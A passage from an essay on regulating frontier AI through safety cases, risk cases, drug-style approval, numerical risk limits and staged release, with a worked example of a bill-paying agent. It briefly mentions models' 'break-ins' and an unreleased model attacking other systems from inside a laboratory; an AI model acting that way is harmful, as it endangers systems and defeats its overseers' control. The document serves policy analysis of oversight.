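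According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups.

The fatal hazard was on the list, but nobody had finished assessing it. A regulator could prevent that mistake without any expertise, by rejecting every safety case with unresolved hazards. Hazards missing from the list are harder to deal with, and an AI developer's list is likely to omit more of them than an aircraft manufacturer's.

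Problems like those in the Nimrod case had been reported before. Haddon-Cave recounts that a former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. The inspector also said they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

### The objection from confirmation bias

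Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases are flawed as a method, as well as in how people use them. Her main objection, as Hawkins summarises it, is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says research has shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

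AI companies are not immune, as Anthropic's overly generous first account of its models' break-ins suggests.

Leveson thinks engineers should use hazards to work out safety requirements while they design a system. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a report of one of Leveson's talks, quotes the view that using hazard analysis to prove a system safe is a "futile" goal. In *NYTimes*, a 2014 message to an engineering mailing list, Leveson argued that a compulsory process avoids confirmation bias because companies do not choose which information to give the regulator.

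One of Leveson's favourite examples is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an impressive record. In testimony on offshore drilling, MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson says the Navy lost a submarine every two or three years before 1963 and none in the 48 years after the programme began. That count omits the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without full SUBSAFE certification.

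Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety case rules for North Sea oil platforms, replied to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts the point about confirmation bias and answers that a strong regulator has to challenge every case rigorously. He also disputes the comparison with submarines. Fixed rules could work for submarines because one organisation ran a fleet with only a few designs, whereas oil platforms differ widely and belong to many companies. Fixed rules have an evidence problem too, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

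For frontier AI, Wilkinson has the stronger argument about fixed rules, since nobody yet knows a process that reliably makes a model safe. But his answer to confirmation bias depends on a regulator with enough skill and status to challenge companies, and most AI regulators are new. A government could also adopt part of Leveson's approach by requiring certain tests and making developers submit every result, including bad ones, though developers would still argue about what the results meant.

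Neither side has much data. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Major accidents are rare, and the effect of a safety case is hard to separate from everything else a company does. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) consider confirmation bias a credible objection but reject some others, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

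### Risk cases and other remedies

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to repair them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that their writers would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. The regulator and the armed forces would write them instead of industry, with a major role for front-line staff. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases.

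Clymer and colleagues borrow the term "risk case" for a document in which independent experts would explain how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. The experts would submit it in opposition to the developer's safety case, and the two sides would answer each other, partly in person, before the regulator decided. Clymer and colleagues compare this to putting the AI "on trial". They want regulators to fund the critics so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Auditors would keep checking after release, and the regulator would withdraw its approval if new evidence undermined the safety case.

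Having independent critics review a developer's safety case is a better remedy for confirmation bias than renaming the document, because the critics have a professional reason to look for evidence the developer missed. It also combines the developer's knowledge with an outsider's independence. However, the critics would need access to the model and the developer's records, and they too might fail to imagine the failure that matters. A regulator could test them by giving them old safety cases after deleting any mention of a known hazard. If they usually missed the omission, their failure to find problems with a new model would be weak evidence that it was safe.

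### Approval on the model of drug regulation

Under approval regulation, a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The US adopted this system for drugs after a disaster in 1937. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that a company sold a liquid strep-throat medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

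*Certified Safe* proposes a similar system for AI models that use more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would need permission to train such a model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one.

*An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that testing and the regulator's power to veto products strengthen each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because approval depends on it, and they have a reason to behave well because they will need approval for their next product. But the system relies on several assumptions.

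| Assumption | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | A molecule does not change after approval | Customers can retrain a model or give it new tools |
| Officials know what to look for | Scientists have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades | Nobody has a complete list of possible harms |
| Tests can measure the risk | Trials produce data that fit standard probability models | Rare or deliberate misbehaviour may not appear in tests |
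| Officials can see the tests | Companies register their trials | Developers run many tests in private |
| An unreleased product is harmless | A failed drug usually stays on the shelf | A thief could steal a model, or it could attack other systems from inside a laboratory |
| Officials can find the companies | Drug makers are well known | Few companies can afford frontier training, but cheaper methods could change that |

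Carpenter and Ezell conclude that copying drug regulation unchanged would suit frontier AI badly, although better tests and more experience could improve the fit. They also worry about what would count as a new product, which companies would need approval and how officials would catch those that ignored the rules. Weak tests alone are a poor reason to give up the veto, since a regulator can refuse permission when the evidence is poor. The danger from unreleased models is a reason to place the veto before training or internal use.

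A regulator also should not rely on promises of later evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research. If officials approve an AI system on limited evidence, the approval should expire unless the developer provides the promised evidence.

### Risk limits and the burden of proof

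Even if developers bear the burden of proof, somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a system's risk would be unacceptable if it had at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that killed 1,000 or more people. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the period an approval covers. If that period were a year, their limit would be 10,000 times looser for harm on a roughly similar scale. Neither group recommends its number as law, but a regulator would make very different decisions depending on which one it used.

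Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to set lower limits on the likelihood of more severe harms. Aviation authorities use a grid that combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity, and they allow minor problems to be far more likely than crashes. Clymer and colleagues would extend the grid to cover harms ranging from tens of deaths to the loss of human control over the future.

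Nobody could verify the stricter limit by observation, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. A developer would have to argue from the system's design and safeguards, and a company under pressure could easily choose favourable estimates. The limit would still be useful because reviewers could use it to judge how strong the argument has to be.

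Another standard, from British safety law, requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A regulator can apply it without knowing the exact risk, by asking whether the developer has left out a safeguard, such as live monitoring of its tests, that would cost little compared with the risk it removes. This standard works well for poorly understood systems, but only if the remaining risk is tolerable. Many regulators therefore combine it with an upper limit on risk that companies must meet whatever the cost.

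### One decision under ten rules

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent that pays companies' bills. Customers would use it to make 100,000 payments a day, and the regulator would tolerate one wrong payment in a million. The agent has made 10,000 payments in realistic tests and sent none to the wrong account, but nobody knows what might cause a wrong payment.

By the rule of three, an agent that passes all 10,000 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as three in 10,000, which is 300 times the limit. It would then make 30 wrong payments a day instead of one every ten days. An agent that just met the limit would have a 99% chance of passing all the tests, but one that failed ten times as often would still have a 90% chance. If the regulator had thought those two possibilities equally likely before the tests, it should now raise the chance that the agent meets the limit only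 from 50% to 52%.

| Rule | What the regulator would do | Who mostly bears the remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Allow sales once the developer publishes its results | Customers |
| Incident reports | Allow sales and wait for reports | The first customers who lose money |
| Access for testers | Allow sales while outsiders look for faults | Customers, unless testers find the faults first |
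| Stated assumptions | Allow sales if a list is enough; refuse if the developer must show that its tests cover every kind of failure | Customers under the weak version, the developer under the strong one |
| Limits on use | Allow only small payments to accounts the customer has paid before | Customers, but their losses are smaller |
| Staged release | Allow 1,000 payments a day at first and check each one | Early customers, and whoever pays for the checks |
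| Independent review | Ask whether the tests were realistic, then apply another rule | Whoever bears it under that rule |
| Safety case | Refuse for now and ask for more than test results | The developer and customers who want the agent |
| Numerical limit | Refuse until the evidence supports one in a million | The developer and customers who want the agent |
| Proof | Refuse until the developer proves that no payment can go wrong | The same people, perhaps permanently |

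For this agent, staged release looks like the best choice. Suppose the developer allows 1,000 payments a day in the first month, 10,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. At the highest failure rate consistent with the tests, customers would suffer about nine wrong payments in the first month, compared with about 900 under an immediate full release. Three months without a failure would support the one-in-a-million limit. But an agent that only just met the limit would probably make a few errors in that time, so the developer would need a better agent or a longer trial. The developer would also have to keep the same version throughout.

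A safety case could justify a quicker release if the developer added a checker. To bring three failures in 10,000 down to one in a million, the checker could miss at most one in 300 of the agent's errors. The developer could support that by planting 900 wrong payments and showing that the checker stopped them all. However, the agent has not made any errors yet, so nobody knows whether the planted errors resemble the ones it would make. It would be safer to use ordinary software that blocks any payment to an account the customer has not approved. That would stop the agent from paying a stranger, whatever caused the error, but not from paying the wrong approved supplier.

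The government could also make the developer reimburse customers for every wrong payment. Customers could then start using the agent sooner, and the company that knows most about it would bear more of the financial risk. This works for financial losses because a company can repay them. If a failure could kill thousands of people, no company could make up for the harm, and a regulator should refuse permission even after the same 10,000 clean tests.
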